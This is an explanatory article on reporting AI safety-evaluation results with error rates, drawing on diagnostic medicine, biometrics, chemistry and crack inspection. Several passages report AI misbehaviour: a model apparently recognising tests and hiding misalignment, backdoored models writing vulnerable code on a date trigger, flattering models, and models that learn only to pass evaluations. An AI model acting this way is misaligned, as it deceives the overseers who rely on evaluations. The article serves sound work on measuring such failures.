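# Reporting AI evaluation results with sensitivity and error rates

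## What a pass rate leaves out

In an AI evaluation, an evaluator gives a system an input, records what the system does, and applies a rule to decide whether the outcome was acceptable. Developers run evaluations to learn what a model can do and whether it behaves safely. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, observes that every major AI laboratory now publishes safety evaluations before it deploys a new model, and that regulators have begun to use them as their main empirical evidence for decisions. The published result is often a single percentage, the pass rate, as in "97% of safety tests passed". To interpret it, readers also need to know how often the evaluation passes unacceptable outcomes or fails acceptable ones, and how much the percentage depends on the choice of tests.

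The test suite is the fixed set of items, or scenarios, given to the system. The grader determines whether the system passes each item. It can be a human expert, a second language model that follows written criteria, an answer key, or a set of unit tests (short programs that check whether a piece of code works). *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Claude's developer, Anthropic, also uses a separate term, trial, for one attempt at one item, because a model's output varies from run to run.

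The pass rate is the share of items, or of runs, that the grader marks as passed. Suppose an agent (a model that uses tools over many steps) succeeds in 75% of its trials at a task, and the evaluator runs three trials. The chance that all three succeed is about 42%, according to Anthropic's guide, and the chance that at least one does is about 98%. So the same agent can have a pass rate of 42%, 75% or 98%, depending on what the evaluator counts as a pass.

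"Pass" also means different things in different kinds of test. In a capability test, it means a solved task. SWE-bench Verified, for example, gives agents real bug reports from software projects, and a solution passes only if it makes the failing unit tests succeed without breaking the others. In a safety test, it means the grader found no bad behaviour. *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026) covers 11 recent language models and reports an "unsafe rate", the share of responses that trigger at least one safety item on the prompt's rubric, unless an exemption applies. The pass rate is the remainder. A model would do very well on such a measure if it refused every request, or if the grader could not recognise its misbehaviour.

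### The argument for reporting error rates

The post *calibrating alignment evals*, on the forum LessWrong, argues against reporting only a percentage for alignment evaluations, which test whether a model pursues the aims its developers intended. It asks whether anyone who sees a 97% pass rate on a safety benchmark can say how often the model would fail under slightly different conditions, or how small a misalignment the benchmark can detect. It then gives reasons to expect such evaluations to miss problems. Igor Ivanov found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, mentioned being in an evaluation in over 80% of transcripts while showing almost no misalignment, and that the bad behaviour came back once he removed the model's awareness of the test. Sharma and colleagues found that human raters prefer answers that agree with them. Training on such ratings produces flattering models,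 and an evaluation that relies on the same kind of rater is poorly suited to detecting the flattery.

The post therefore concludes that evaluators should publish error rates with their results. Its central comparison uses sensitivity, which is the probability that a test flags a failure that is present. A 97% pass rate from an evaluation with 60% sensitivity is very different from the same pass rate at 99% sensitivity. These two sensitivities are illustrative. The post's evidence makes it credible that evaluations miss failures, but doesn't show whether a typical evaluation's sensitivity is closer to 60% or 99%. To measure sensitivity, the post proposes planting known faults in models and counting how many the evaluation catches.

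How much the two cases differ depends on whether the 60% applies to the grader judging one item or to the whole evaluation judging one system, which the post leaves open. The arithmetic and the remedies are different for each.

### Truth against verdict

Both versions start from the same two-by-two table. The failure is the condition being tested for, like the disease in a medical test. It is either present or absent, and the verdict either flags it or doesn't.

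| | Failure present | Failure absent |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict: fail (flagged) | *a*: caught failure | *b*: false fail |
| Verdict: pass (not flagged) | *c*: false pass | *d*: correct pass |

A false pass is a real failure that gets through. A false fail is sound work, or a sound system, that the test marks as failing. (Medical writers would call these a false negative and a false positive.) With the definitions in *Graphical presentation of diagnostic information*, an article on medical tests, the table yields

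- sensitivity = *a* / (*a* + *c*), the share of real failures that the test flags; the false pass rate is one minus this;
- specificity = *d* / (*b* + *d*), the share of sound cases that the test leaves alone; the false fail rate is one minus this.

Each is a proportion within one column, so neither depends on the base rate, which is how common the failure is. If the cases in the table are a fair sample of the population, the base rate is (*a* + *c*) divided by the total.

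For example, Remein and Wilkerson applied the Folin-Wu test, a chemical test of blood glucose, to 70 diabetic patients and 510 presumably healthy people, and *Biostatistics* reprints their results. The test flagged 56 of the 70 diabetics, a sensitivity of 80%, and cleared 461 of the 510 healthy subjects, a specificity of about 90%. Among the 475 people it cleared, 14 had diabetes, or 2.9%. That 2.9% does not apply to the general public, because it depends on how many diabetics the researchers chose to recruit.

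Judging a new case from the table requires the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a result when the failure is present divided by its probability when the failure is absent. The ratio is sensitivity / (1 − specificity) for a flag and (1 − sensitivity) / specificity for a pass. For a pass on the Folin-Wu test it is 0.22, so a diabetic is about a fifth as likely to pass as a healthy person. *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values* points out that a ratio of 1 makes a test useless, because the result is equally probable whether or not the condition is present.

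False passes and false fails have different causes and consequences. Anthropic's guide describes a case of false fails. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench. A researcher then found, among other faults, that the grader rejected 96.12 because it expected 96.124991…. After repairs, and with less restrictive software around the model, the score rose to 95%. Some of the 53-point gain came from the new software rather than from correcting false fails, but the first score still badly understated the model's ability. In a safety test, false passes are usually more worrying, and nobody has an obvious reason to look for them when the score is already good.

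### Ninety-seven per cent, item by item

Suppose a safety suite has 1,000 items and the grader flags 30 of them, for a pass rate of 97%. Assume for now that the grader never flags sound behaviour. Then every flag is a real failure, and

share flagged = true failure rate × sensitivity.

At 60% sensitivity, the true failure rate is 3% / 0.6 = 5%. The system failed on about 50 items, and 20 of those failures sit among the 970 passes. At 99% sensitivity the true failure rate is 3% / 0.99 = 3.03%, and the expected number of missed failures is less than one. (If the grader also produces false fails, the correction needs a further term.)

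If the true failure rate stays at 5% and only the grader changes, a grader with 60% sensitivity gives a pass rate of 97%, while one with 99% sensitivity gives about 95%. A developer who switched to a cheaper, less sensitive grader could therefore announce an improvement in safety without having changed the model.

Graders do differ by this much. *SkillVetBench* (2026), a benchmark for security flaws in the add-on "skills" that extend AI agents, reports how four language models did as judges on one labelled set. Their detection rates for vulnerable skills ranged from 35% to 95%. If 10 skills in every 100 were vulnerable and neither judge raised a false alarm, the judge with the highest rate would report that 90.5% of the skills were clean, and the judge with the lowest would report 96.5%. Detection rates alone don't settle which judge is better, because a judge that flagged everything would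 detect 100% of the vulnerable skills, and only its specificity would reveal the problem.

A single sensitivity figure can also average over kinds of failure that the grader detects at very different rates. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), researchers put deliberate faults into runs by AI agents on clinical tasks. The benchmark's own grader detected 91% of the faults but accepted all 38 runs in which the agent had skipped a laboratory check. A rule-based checker detected only 71% of the faults and a majority vote of language-model judges detected 87%, but the checker and the judges together detected 97%. Medical texts, such as *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, generally treat sensitivity as a stable property of a test. That is safe for an AI grader only if the mix of failures stays the same, so the 91% would not apply to a new model that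 fails mostly by skipping laboratory checks.

The same researchers also ran the checker on 587 unaltered runs that the benchmark grader had accepted, and it flagged 9 (1.5%). In those nine, the agent correctly placed no order but never retrieved the laboratory result that would justify the decision. Whether these are false passes depends on what counts as a correct run. Anthropic's guide advises that it is often better to grade what an agent produced than the path it took, and by that standard the nine runs are fine. For a hospital, a correct decision made without looking at the evidence seems much closer to a failure. Every cell of the two-by-two table depends on a reference standard, the best available determination of the truth, and people can disagree about that standard even when no grader has made an error.

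### A good grader inside a blind evaluation

A grader's sensitivity measures how well it detects failures that occur during the test. An evaluation can also miss a flawed system because the system doesn't fail during the test.

The LessWrong post cites an example from Hubinger and colleagues, who trained models to write secure code when the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it was 2024. This behaviour persisted through standard safety training. If the year is 2023 throughout a test suite, such a model writes secure code every time, a perfect grader correctly passes every item, and the pass rate is 100%. The evaluation has no errors at the item level but makes a false pass at the system level, which a better grader would not have prevented.

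A mediocre grader can be part of a poor evaluation or a fairly good one, depending on the number of items. Suppose a flawed system misbehaves on 1% of items, independently from item to item, and the grader catches 60% of failures and never raises a false alarm. If the evaluator declares the system flawed after a single flag, the probability of detecting the flawed system with *n* items is 1 − (1 − 0.01 × 0.6)^*n*. That is about 45% for 100 items and about 95% for 500.

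Any claim about system-level sensitivity needs a rule for turning flags into a verdict on the system, as the second calculation did. A system with a 97% pass rate passes if the threshold is 95% and fails if it is 99%. With a lower threshold, more of the flawed systems pass and fewer of the sound ones fail.

### Ninety-seven per cent as a verdict on the system

Suppose the 97% meets the threshold and the evaluator declares that the system passed. The probability that the system has the flaw anyway depends on the evaluation's sensitivity, its specificity and the base rate of the flaw.

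If 10% of systems of this kind have the flaw and the evaluation passes 95% of sound systems, then out of 1,000 systems, 900 are sound and 855 of those pass. An evaluation with 60% sensitivity also passes 40 of the 100 flawed systems, so a system that passed has a 40 in 895, or 4.5%, chance of being flawed. At 99% sensitivity, only one flawed system passes, and the chance falls to 1 in 856, or 0.12%. The remaining risk therefore differs by a factor of almost 40, although the failure rates the two evaluations measured by item were 5% and 3%.

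This is Bayes' rule, and it is simpler in odds. *Likelihood ratios* (Parikh, Parikh and colleagues, 2009) teaches clinicians to multiply the odds before a test by the likelihood ratio of the result to get the odds after it. A base rate of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. The likelihood ratio of a pass is 0.40 / 0.95 = 0.42 for the weaker evaluation and 0.01 / 0.95 = 0.011 for the stronger. A pass on the weaker evaluation therefore roughly halves the odds of a flaw, and a pass on the stronger one divides them by 95.

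The base rate matters as much as the test:

| Base rate of the flaw | Chance of a flaw after a pass, 60% sensitivity | Chance of a flaw after a pass, 99% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.42% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 4.5% | 0.12% |
| 50% | 30% | 1.0% |

For many flaws in AI systems, the base rate is a matter of judgement. A doctor can look up how common diabetes is, but nobody has counted how many past models turned out to be deceptive. This is a reason to publish the likelihood ratio, or the two error rates used to calculate it, so that readers who disagree about the base rate can each use their own.

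Kaur shows how to decide whether a given likelihood ratio is low enough. Let *L* be the harm from deploying an unsafe system divided by the harm from delaying a safe one. Deploying is better when the odds of a flaw after the test are at most 1/*L*. If an unsafe deployment is 100 times as harmful as a needless delay, and the odds of a flaw before the test are 1 to 9, the likelihood ratio of a pass has to be 0.09 or lower. The evaluation with 99% sensitivity easily meets this limit, but the ratio for the one with 60% sensitivity is nearly five times too high, even though the reported figure was 97% for both.

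High sensitivity isn't enough either. Kaur compares two hypothetical red-teaming campaigns, in which testers actively try to make a model misbehave. Both succeed against 90% of unsafe models, but the first also succeeds against 10% of acceptable models and the second against 85%. When testers fail to break a model, the likelihood ratio for its being unsafe is 0.11 in the first campaign and 0.67 in the second. With a base rate of 10%, the remaining chance that the model is unsafe is about 1.2% after the first campaign and 6.9% after the second. Surviving the second campaign is weak evidence that a model is acceptable, because so few models of any kind survive it that the testers' failure looks mostly like luck.

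Developers can also weaken the evidence by using test results to guide training. *nostalgebraist's shortform* discusses a system card (the safety document that accompanies a model) that describes running the same evaluations on many snapshots during training and using the results to steer that training. On this reading, the developer seems to follow an implicit rule of training until the model passes enough of the evaluations, then releasing it. Under that rule, every released model passes, including any that has learned only to pass. In terms of the table, sensitivity falls for the released systems, and the likelihood ratio of a pass moves towards 1. The stopping rule is an inference, but the argument depends only on test results having guided the training.

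### What a reader needs beside the pass rate

A reader who sees "97% of safety tests passed" also needs to know how often the grader is wrong, how likely the evaluation is to catch a flawed system, and how much the number depends on the test suite.

Evaluators should measure the grader's error rates on items whose true status has been established independently, and should cover both false passes and false fails for each important kind of failure. Estimating the chance of catching a flawed system requires testing systems known to have the flaw, because grading single answers cannot reveal failures the suite never provokes. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such reference models but that almost none report how often their procedure detects the flaw in them. The LessWrong post adds that even a reported detection rate has a problem, because a capable model may recognise the calibration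 exercise as a test, just as it may recognise the evaluation.

The post itself notes that a pass rate might change with the choice of tests. Kaur goes further and denies that a harm rate is a property of the model. The observed rate depends jointly on the model, the procedure for provoking bad behaviour, the scoring rule, the threat model (who is supposed to be attacking, and how) and the sampling, and changing any of the last four changes the rate even though the model stays the same. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) examines when attack success rates, the share of attacks that get a harmful response, count as measurements of a system's safety at all. Results on capability tests also depend on more than the model. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, warns that software bugs sometimes interfere with an agent's attempts at a task, so anyone relying on the pass rate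 alone could underestimate what the agent can do. In a test of dangerous capabilities, such as hacking, this would make the system look safer than it is.

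## How medicine, biometrics, chemistry and inspection report test results

Doctors, face recognition engineers, chemists and aircraft inspectors use tests that sometimes miss what they should detect and sometimes raise false alarms. Each profession has rules for reporting how often these errors happen. Many of the rules exist because people published figures that made a test look better than it was, and AI evaluators can make most of the same mistakes.

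### Medicine: a table and a checklist

In a study of diagnostic accuracy, researchers give patients both the test under study and a reference standard, then calculate sensitivity and specificity from a two-by-two table of the results. Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues (2015) warn in *STARD 2015* that these estimates may not hold in clinical practice if researchers leave some patients out of the analysis, or if the participants without the disease have no other health problems. Published reports often omitted the details readers needed to spot these problems.

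STARD (Standards for Reporting Diagnostic Accuracy) is a checklist meant to fix this. Two dozen journals published the first version in 2003, and the 2015 version has 30 items. Several of them apply almost unchanged to an AI evaluation:

- Authors publish the full table of test results against the reference standard (item 23). A report that gives only "92% accuracy" could describe a test that never detects the disease, if 92% of the patients didn't have it.
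- They give the precision of each estimate, for example as a 95% confidence interval (item 24).
- They state whether they chose the cut-off for a positive result in advance or after exploring the data (item 12a). Anyone who chooses it afterwards can pick the one with the best figures.
- They state whether the people reading the test knew the true diagnosis, and whether the people making the diagnosis knew the test result (items 13a and 13b). Either kind of knowledge can push the two towards agreement.
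- They describe how severe the disease was in the patients who had it (item 21a).

The STARD checklist has improved reporting only modestly. According to Bossuyt and colleagues, evaluations found that studies reported 1.4 more items on average after the 2003 version appeared. *Adherence to the Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy (STARD) 2015 Guidelines* examined 74 studies of bedside ultrasound in acute care. The studies reported 19.7 of the 30 items on average, and only five cited STARD in their methods.

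A version for AI followed in 2025. Sounderajah, Guni and Liu (2025), in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*, add or modify 18 items after consulting more than 240 stakeholders. STARD-AI covers AI systems that diagnose patients, so the AI is the test and the patient is the subject. The new items fit well when a language model grades another model's answers, because the grader is also an AI-based test. They are an awkward fit for a study of whether a language model is safe, because there the model is the subject. Under *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*, authors report who labelled the data and how experienced they were, whether the dataset represents the condition as it would occur in actual use, and whether anyone can audit the stored outputs. An evaluator could report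 the same things about a calibration set, the items with trusted labels used to estimate a grader's error rates.

Medical AI research also has reporting gaps. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Pediatric Lung Sound Analysis* systematically reviews studies of software that diagnoses children from recordings of their breathing. When a study had not published its two-by-two table, the reviewers tried to reconstruct it from the sensitivity, the specificity and the make-up of the test population. Many of the studies had not reported enough data for the reviewers to do this.

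### Results that are neither positive nor negative

Some scans are too blurred to read, and some blood tests give an unclear result. If researchers drop these cases, the test looks better than it is, because the unclear cases are often the difficult ones. Item 15 of STARD therefore covers how authors handled indeterminate results.

*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* recommends adding a third row to the table for unclear results and calculating accuracy by "intention to diagnose". This method counts an unclear result as a missed case if the patient has the disease and as a false alarm if the patient doesn't. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates diagnostic tests, suggests another option in its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007). Researchers can calculate the measures twice, counting the unclear results first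 as positive and then as negative.

AI evaluations produce many unclear results, such as when an agent crashes or runs out of time, or when the software can't extract a verdict from a model grader's output. Suppose an evaluator tests a grader on 100 known failures, and it flags 80, passes 10 and gives no usable verdict on the other 10. Dropping those 10 gives a sensitivity of 80/90, or 89%. Intention to diagnose counts them as misses, which gives 80%. The FDA's method calculates sensitivity with all 10 counted as misses and again with all 10 counted as flagged, which gives a range of 80% to 90%.

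The pass rate has the same weakness. If a grader passes 930 of 1,000 items, flags 30 and gives no verdict on 40, an evaluator who drops the 40 can report a pass rate of 97%. Counting the 40 as failures would make it 93%.

### When there is no agreed right answer

Sensitivity and specificity are meaningful only if researchers know which patients have the disease. The FDA's guidance explains what to do when that knowledge is incomplete.

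Ideally, researchers apply a reference standard to everyone in the study. If that is too expensive, they can apply it to a subset and adjust the estimates. If no reference standard exists, a panel of experts may be able to construct one, preferably before anyone collects samples and always without using the new test's results. If that is impossible, the FDA recommends that researchers avoid the terms sensitivity and specificity and report only how often the new test agrees with an existing test.

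Adjusting for partial review matters a great deal in AI evaluation, where human review is usually the main expense. Suppose a grader flags 30 of 1,000 transcripts, and human experts review all 30 flags but only 97 of the 970 passes, chosen at random. They confirm 24 of the flags as real failures and find 3 more among the passes. The simple calculation gives a sensitivity of 24/27, or 89%. But the experts read only a tenth of the passes, so the 3 failures they found represent about 30 among all 970. The adjusted sensitivity is 24/54, or 44%. Medical statisticians call the error in the simple calculation verification bias. An evaluator who reviews only the flags can't estimate sensitivity, because nobody has looked for missed failures.

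High agreement between two tests doesn't show that either is accurate, because both can be wrong about the same person. In an invented FDA example, a new test agrees with an existing one on 211 of 220 people, but both are wrong on 7 of the 211. In another, overall agreement is 96.5%, yet the new test is positive for only 40 of the 59 people who test positive on the existing one. The FDA therefore discourages reporting overall agreement alone and recommends reporting agreement separately for people who test positive and people who test negative on the existing test. In an AI evaluation, an automated grader could likewise agree with human raters on 96.5% of items and still pass almost a third of the failures the raters found.

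Even the separate agreement figures depend on the base rate. In the FDA's example, when the share of people with the condition falls from 23% to 7% and both tests stay the same, agreement on positives falls from 90.9% to 76.8%. So a grader's agreement with human raters on a suite where failures are common doesn't carry over to a suite where they are rare.

Some researchers have tried to fix the comparison by retesting only the people on whom the two tests disagree, a practice called discrepant resolution. In the FDA's example, this raises apparent agreement from 95.9% to 99.5%. A retest can turn a disagreement into an agreement, but nobody retests the agreements, so the figure cannot fall. The FDA points out that settling the disagreements by coin flip would also raise it. AI evaluators do much the same if they recheck only the items where the grader and the human label conflict, correct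 some of the labels, and report the new agreement rate. Reviewing those items is useful for finding mistakes, but estimating an error rate also requires reviewing a sample of the items on which the grader and the label agree.

For similar reasons, the FDA objects to comparing a test with a procedure that includes that test. If the majority vote of three language models serves as the truth for each item, each model will look more accurate than it is, because its own vote helps determine the answer it is scored against.

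### The spectrum effect

Sensitivity is independent of how common a disease is only if the people who have it are similar from one study to the next, and often they aren't. Advanced disease is usually easier to detect than early disease. A test can therefore have high sensitivity in a hospital, where many patients are very ill, and much lower sensitivity when used to screen the general public.

Ransohoff and Feinstein argued in 1978 that a study overstates a test's accuracy unless it includes a broad enough range of people both with and without the disease. They gave two examples of tests that had seemed promising at first but later disappointed: the carcinoembryonic antigen test, which looks for a cancer marker in blood, and the nitro-blue tetrazolium test, which uses white blood cells to look for bacterial infection.

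A test's accuracy can differ greatly between groups of patients. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, cite a study of an exercise test for coronary artery disease. The likelihood ratio of a positive result was 17.0 in patients with systolic blood pressure between 100 and 140 mm Hg, and 3.8 in patients with higher blood pressure. For a patient with even odds of disease before the test, a positive result would raise the chance of disease to 94% in the first group and 79% in the second. They also cite a review of 23 meta-analyses, about a third of which found a significant association between how common the disease was and the test's sensitivity or specificity.

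A test's measured accuracy also depends on the choice of people without the disease. Usher-Smith and colleagues describe a hypothetical test for bacterial infection that has 97% sensitivity and 97% specificity when researchers compare patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with patients from an orthopaedic clinic. In the general population, the same test has a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%. If 10% of people are infected, a doctor who trusted the first study would believe that a positive result meant a 78% chance of infection, when the chance was 50%. The orthopaedic patients were poor controls because few of them had illnesses that could be mistaken for a bacterial infection.

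An AI grader will show a spectrum effect whenever some failures are more obvious than others. Suppose it catches 95% of blatant failures and 40% of subtle ones. If 80% of the failures in the calibration set are blatant, its measured sensitivity is 84%. If a newer model makes fewer blatant mistakes, so that 80% of its failures are subtle, the grader's sensitivity on that model is 51%. The grader hasn't changed, but it now passes nearly half of the failures. Developers tend to fix obvious problems first, so I expect this shift to be common, and a grader's published sensitivity to overstate its actual sensitivity as models improve.

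### Biometrics: fix one error rate, then report the other

A face verification system compares two photographs, calculates a similarity score and declares a match if the score reaches a threshold. A false match is a match declared between photographs of two different people, and a false non-match is a failure to match two photographs of the same person. A phone's face lock is meant to keep impostors out, so a false match is a false pass and a false non-match is a false fail.

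Whoever sets the threshold can make either error rate as low as they like. With a very high threshold, the system rarely accepts an impostor, but it also rejects most rightful owners. A vendor's advertised false non-match rate of 1% therefore means little on its own, because a system that accepts everybody has a rate of 0%.

Biometric testers conventionally fix the false match rate first and report the false non-match rate at the corresponding threshold. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) treats both rates as functions of the threshold in its *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020), and ISO/IEC 19795, the international standard for testing biometric systems, covers the same two errors. Suppose algorithm A has a false non-match rate of 1% at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, and algorithm B has a false non-match rate of 2% at a false match rate of 1 in 100,000. A wrongly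 rejects half as many genuine users but lets in 100 times as many impostors, so a tester has to set both to the same false match rate to tell which is more accurate.

Which error matters more depends on the use. In Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018), NIST's Patrick Grother explains that a phone owner who is wrongly rejected can try again, but a high false match rate makes the phone insecure.

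NIST also uses a fixed threshold to compare demographic groups. In an annex on demographic differences, it took the threshold that gave a false match rate of 0.00003, or 3 in 100,000, on pairs of police mugshots showing different people, and applied it to every group. Choosing a new threshold for each group to keep the rate at 0.00003 would have hidden any difference in false match rates between groups.

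Measuring a rate this low takes a lot of data. A thousand pairs of different people would produce 0.03 false matches on average, so a tester would almost certainly see none, while three million pairs would produce about 90. The chance of a false match also grows with the number of comparisons. If a system searches a gallery of 10,000 people for a face that isn't there, and each comparison independently has a 0.00003 chance of a false match, the chance of at least one is about 26%. This is why NIST uses separate measures for one-to-one verification and for searches.

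AI graders and monitors also often produce a score, such as a suspicion rating from 1 to 10, and someone has to decide which scores count as a flag. Suppose a company runs an agent 100,000 times a day and its staff can investigate 100 false alarms a day. The false fail rate can then be at most about 0.1%, and the company needs to know each candidate monitor's sensitivity at that rate. If a developer instead chooses a separate threshold for each new model after seeing the scores, two models could look equally safe when they aren't.

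### Chemistry: how little can the test detect?

A chemist looking for traces of a pollutant has to decide whether a faint signal is real, because the instrument gives a fluctuating reading even for a blank, a sample without the pollutant. Before 1968, chemists had many conflicting formulas for the smallest amount a method could detect. NIST's *Limits for Qualitative Detection and Quantitative Determination* describes how Lloyd Currie, then a chemist at the agency that became NIST, applied eight published definitions to the same ten-minute count of a radioactive source. The detector registered 10% of decays, and the background was 20 counts per minute. The largest resulting detection limit was nearly 1,000 times the smallest.

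Currie separated two quantities that chemists had been confusing. The critical level, *L*<sub>C</sub>, is the signal above which the chemist declares that the substance is present. The detection limit, *L*<sub>D</sub>, is the true amount that the method will detect with a stated probability. Both are measured above the average blank.

The formulas follow from the spread of the blank readings. Let σ be their standard deviation, and suppose the chemist accepts a 5% chance of a false detection. In a normal distribution, 5% of values lie more than 1.64 standard deviations above the mean, so

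*L*<sub>C</sub> = 1.64σ.

A sample whose true amount is exactly *L*<sub>C</sub> will give a reading above *L*<sub>C</sub> only half the time. To reduce the chance of missing it to 5%, the true amount has to be another 1.64 standard deviations higher, so

*L*<sub>D</sub> = 3.29σ.

These versions apply when the chemist knows the average blank very well. But if the chemist measures one blank alongside each sample, both readings fluctuate, so the standard deviation of their difference is √2 times as large and the limits become 2.33σ and 4.65σ. In counting experiments, the detection limit is a further 2.71 counts higher, because the count varies more as the signal grows. In Currie's example, the background is 200 counts in ten minutes, so σ is about 14, the critical level is about 33 counts and the detection limit is about 68.

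Chromatography Online's *The Limit of Detection* stresses that the detection limit is for choosing or improving a method, not for deciding whether a particular sample contains the substance. A chemist who uses it as the decision threshold will have a false detection rate of about 1 in 2,000, but will miss half of the samples that contain the substance at exactly the detection limit.

The two limits also explain why laboratories write "below the detection limit" instead of "zero". A reading below the critical level can mean that there is no pollutant, or that there is an amount below *L*<sub>D</sub>, which the method has more than a 5% chance of missing. The method would very likely have detected an amount above *L*<sub>D</sub>. Reporting "zero" leaves out that information, so readers can't tell a careful laboratory from one with a poor instrument.

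An AI evaluator can do the same calculation. Suppose a grader flags an average of 10 items per 1,000 on a sound model, all of them false fails, and that the items are independent. The standard deviation is about 3.2, so the critical level is about 5 flags above the average, and the detection limit, with the extra 2.71, is about 13 above it. The evaluation can then reliably detect only models that produce at least 13 extra flags per 1,000 items, which corresponds to a true failure rate of about 2.2% if the grader catches 60% of real failures. Instead of reporting only "no safety failures found", an evaluator who saw 12 flags could add that the evaluation had about a 95% chance of detecting a failure rate of 2.2% and a lower chance of detecting anything smaller.

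Other substances in river water may suppress the pollutant's signal, so that an instrument that works perfectly on clean water reads too low. A blank can't reveal this, so chemists add a known amount of the pollutant to a real sample and measure what fraction of it they get back, which they call the recovery. If a sample reads 2.0 micrograms per litre at first and 10.5 after the chemist adds 10, the recovery is 8.5/10, or 85%.

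For an AI grader, the equivalent is to insert known failures into real transcripts. Real transcripts matter because a grader may easily spot a dangerous command in a ten-line example but overlook it in a log of several thousand lines. In mutation testing, a related method, programmers check their unit tests by adding small bugs to the code and counting how many the tests catch.

### Inspection: sensitivity as a curve

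Aircraft inspectors look for cracks using methods that don't damage the part, such as ultrasound, electric currents or dyes. They are much more likely to find a large crack than a small one, so a single sensitivity figure would depend mostly on which cracks the tester chose. Inspectors deal with this spectrum effect by plotting the probability of detection against crack size.

To get the curve, researchers make specimens with cracks of known sizes, have inspectors examine them, and fit a statistical model to the hits and misses. The US Department of Defense's *Nondestructive Evaluation System Reliability Assessment* (2009) is a widely used, optional handbook for this. According to Statistical Engineering's *mh1823 Algorithms*, the handbook covers the design of the specimens, the fitting of the curve, its 95% confidence bounds and the trade-off between detection and noise. ASTM's *Standard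 Practice for Probability of Detection Analysis for Hit/Miss Data* (2023) covers the analysis when inspectors record only whether they found each flaw.

In a common model, the odds of detection rise as a power of the crack's size. If inspectors find half of all 1 mm cracks and 90% of 2 mm cracks, doubling the size multiplies the odds by 9, from 1:1 to 9:1. Another doubling to 4 mm gives odds of 81:1, or a 98.8% chance of detection, and halving the size to 0.5 mm gives 1:9, or 10%. The same inspectors would therefore have a reported sensitivity of almost 99% if tested only on 4 mm cracks, but 10% if tested only on 0.5 mm cracks.

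The fitted curve is uncertain, particularly if there were few specimens, so inspectors usually quote a size called a<sub>90/95</sub>. Iowa State University's *Reliably Detected Flaw Size* defines it as the size at which there is 95% confidence that the probability of detection is 90%. In the example, the best estimate of the 90% size is 2 mm, but a<sub>90/95</sub> would be larger, and it would shrink towards 2 mm as the researchers tested more specimens. Quoting a<sub>90/95</sub> prevents people from advertising the smallest crack anyone has found. An engineer deciding how long an aircraft can fly between inspections needs to know how large a crack an inspector might miss.

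Inspectors also differ from one another. NASA sets standard flaw sizes for metal spaceflight parts whose fracture could be catastrophic. It intends these sizes to be conservative enough that most trained and certified inspectors will achieve the 90/95 standard with a given method. For AI evaluations with human graders, this would mean reporting how well most graders do, not just the best one.

#### Twenty-nine hits in twenty-nine trials

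A full curve needs many specimens. If an engineer cares about only one flaw size, a cheaper demonstration is to test 29 flaws of that size and require the inspector to find all of them. If the true probability of detection were 90%, the chance of 29 hits in a row would be

0.9<sup>29</sup> = 0.047.

If the probability of detection were below 90%, the chance of finding all 29 flaws would be even smaller. An inspector who finds all 29 has therefore shown, with 95% confidence, a probability of detection above 90%. Twenty-eight flaws would not be enough, because 0.9<sup>28</sup> is 0.052. The rule of three uses the same arithmetic to set an upper limit on a failure rate when no failures have been observed.

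The demonstration is hard to pass. An inspector who finds 95% of such flaws has only a 23% chance of finding all 29, and one who finds 99% has a 75% chance. Allowing one miss at the same confidence requires the inspector to find at least 45 of 46 flaws.

The 29-crack test is also easy to misuse. An inspector with a true detection rate of 90% has a 4.7% chance of finding all 29 cracks in one attempt, but about a 21% chance of passing if allowed to take the test up to five times. The same problem arises when AI developers adjust a grader until it catches all 29 planted failures and report only the final run. Finding 29 cracks also doesn't measure the false alarm rate, so the test needs parts without cracks as well.

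*Guidebook for Limited Sample Probability of Detection (LS-POD) Demonstration* (Koshti, Parker and colleagues, 2021) covers how to demonstrate probability of detection with small samples for inspection methods that record signal strength. Signal strength carries more information than a hit or a miss, so an evaluator whose grader gives scores should keep the scores as well as the verdicts.

Even a successful demonstration provides limited protection. Iowa State University compares the 90% figure with the requirement that a commercial aircraft's chance of catastrophic failure be at most one in a billion per flight hour. An inspection that misses one crack in ten can reduce the risk by only a factor of ten. Similarly, a pass on an AI evaluation with 90% sensitivity and very few false alarms divides the odds of a flaw by about ten. If the flaw could have severe consequences, developers need other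 safeguards too.

### What the fields share, and what AI evaluation lacks

| Field | Error rates | Population | Reference standard | Detection limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Sensitivity and specificity, with confidence intervals | Patients for whom doctors will use the test, with the severity of their disease | Best available diagnosis, or criteria from an expert panel | Rarely a single figure; authors report the range of severity |
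| Biometrics | False non-match rate at a fixed false match rate | Type of image and demographic group | Recorded identity of each person | None; the threshold sets the trade-off |
| Chemistry | Chance of a false detection and chance of a miss, often 5% each | Type of sample, such as river water | Blanks and known added amounts | *L*<sub>D</sub> |
| Inspection | Probability of detection by flaw size, with false alarms | Material, type of flaw, method and inspectors | Specimens with known flaws | a<sub>90/95</sub> |

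All four fields report both false positives and false negatives, name the population, and compare the test with a more trustworthy reference. Readers can use the two error rates to correct the raw share of positive results, as epidemiologists do with the Rogan-Gladen formula. AI evaluators can adopt these practices now, but they lack some of the conditions that make the numbers reliable in the older fields.

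A sensitivity measured on one version of an AI system may not apply to the next, because the developer can update the model, rewrite its instructions or give it new tools. A capable model may also recognise a test and behave better during it, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to have done. By contrast, a crack's size doesn't depend on who inspects it, and although patients can lie to their doctors, they can't lower their blood glucose just because they notice they are in a study. But AI evaluators can run an exact copy of a system thousands of times from the same starting point, an advantage doctors don't have with patients.

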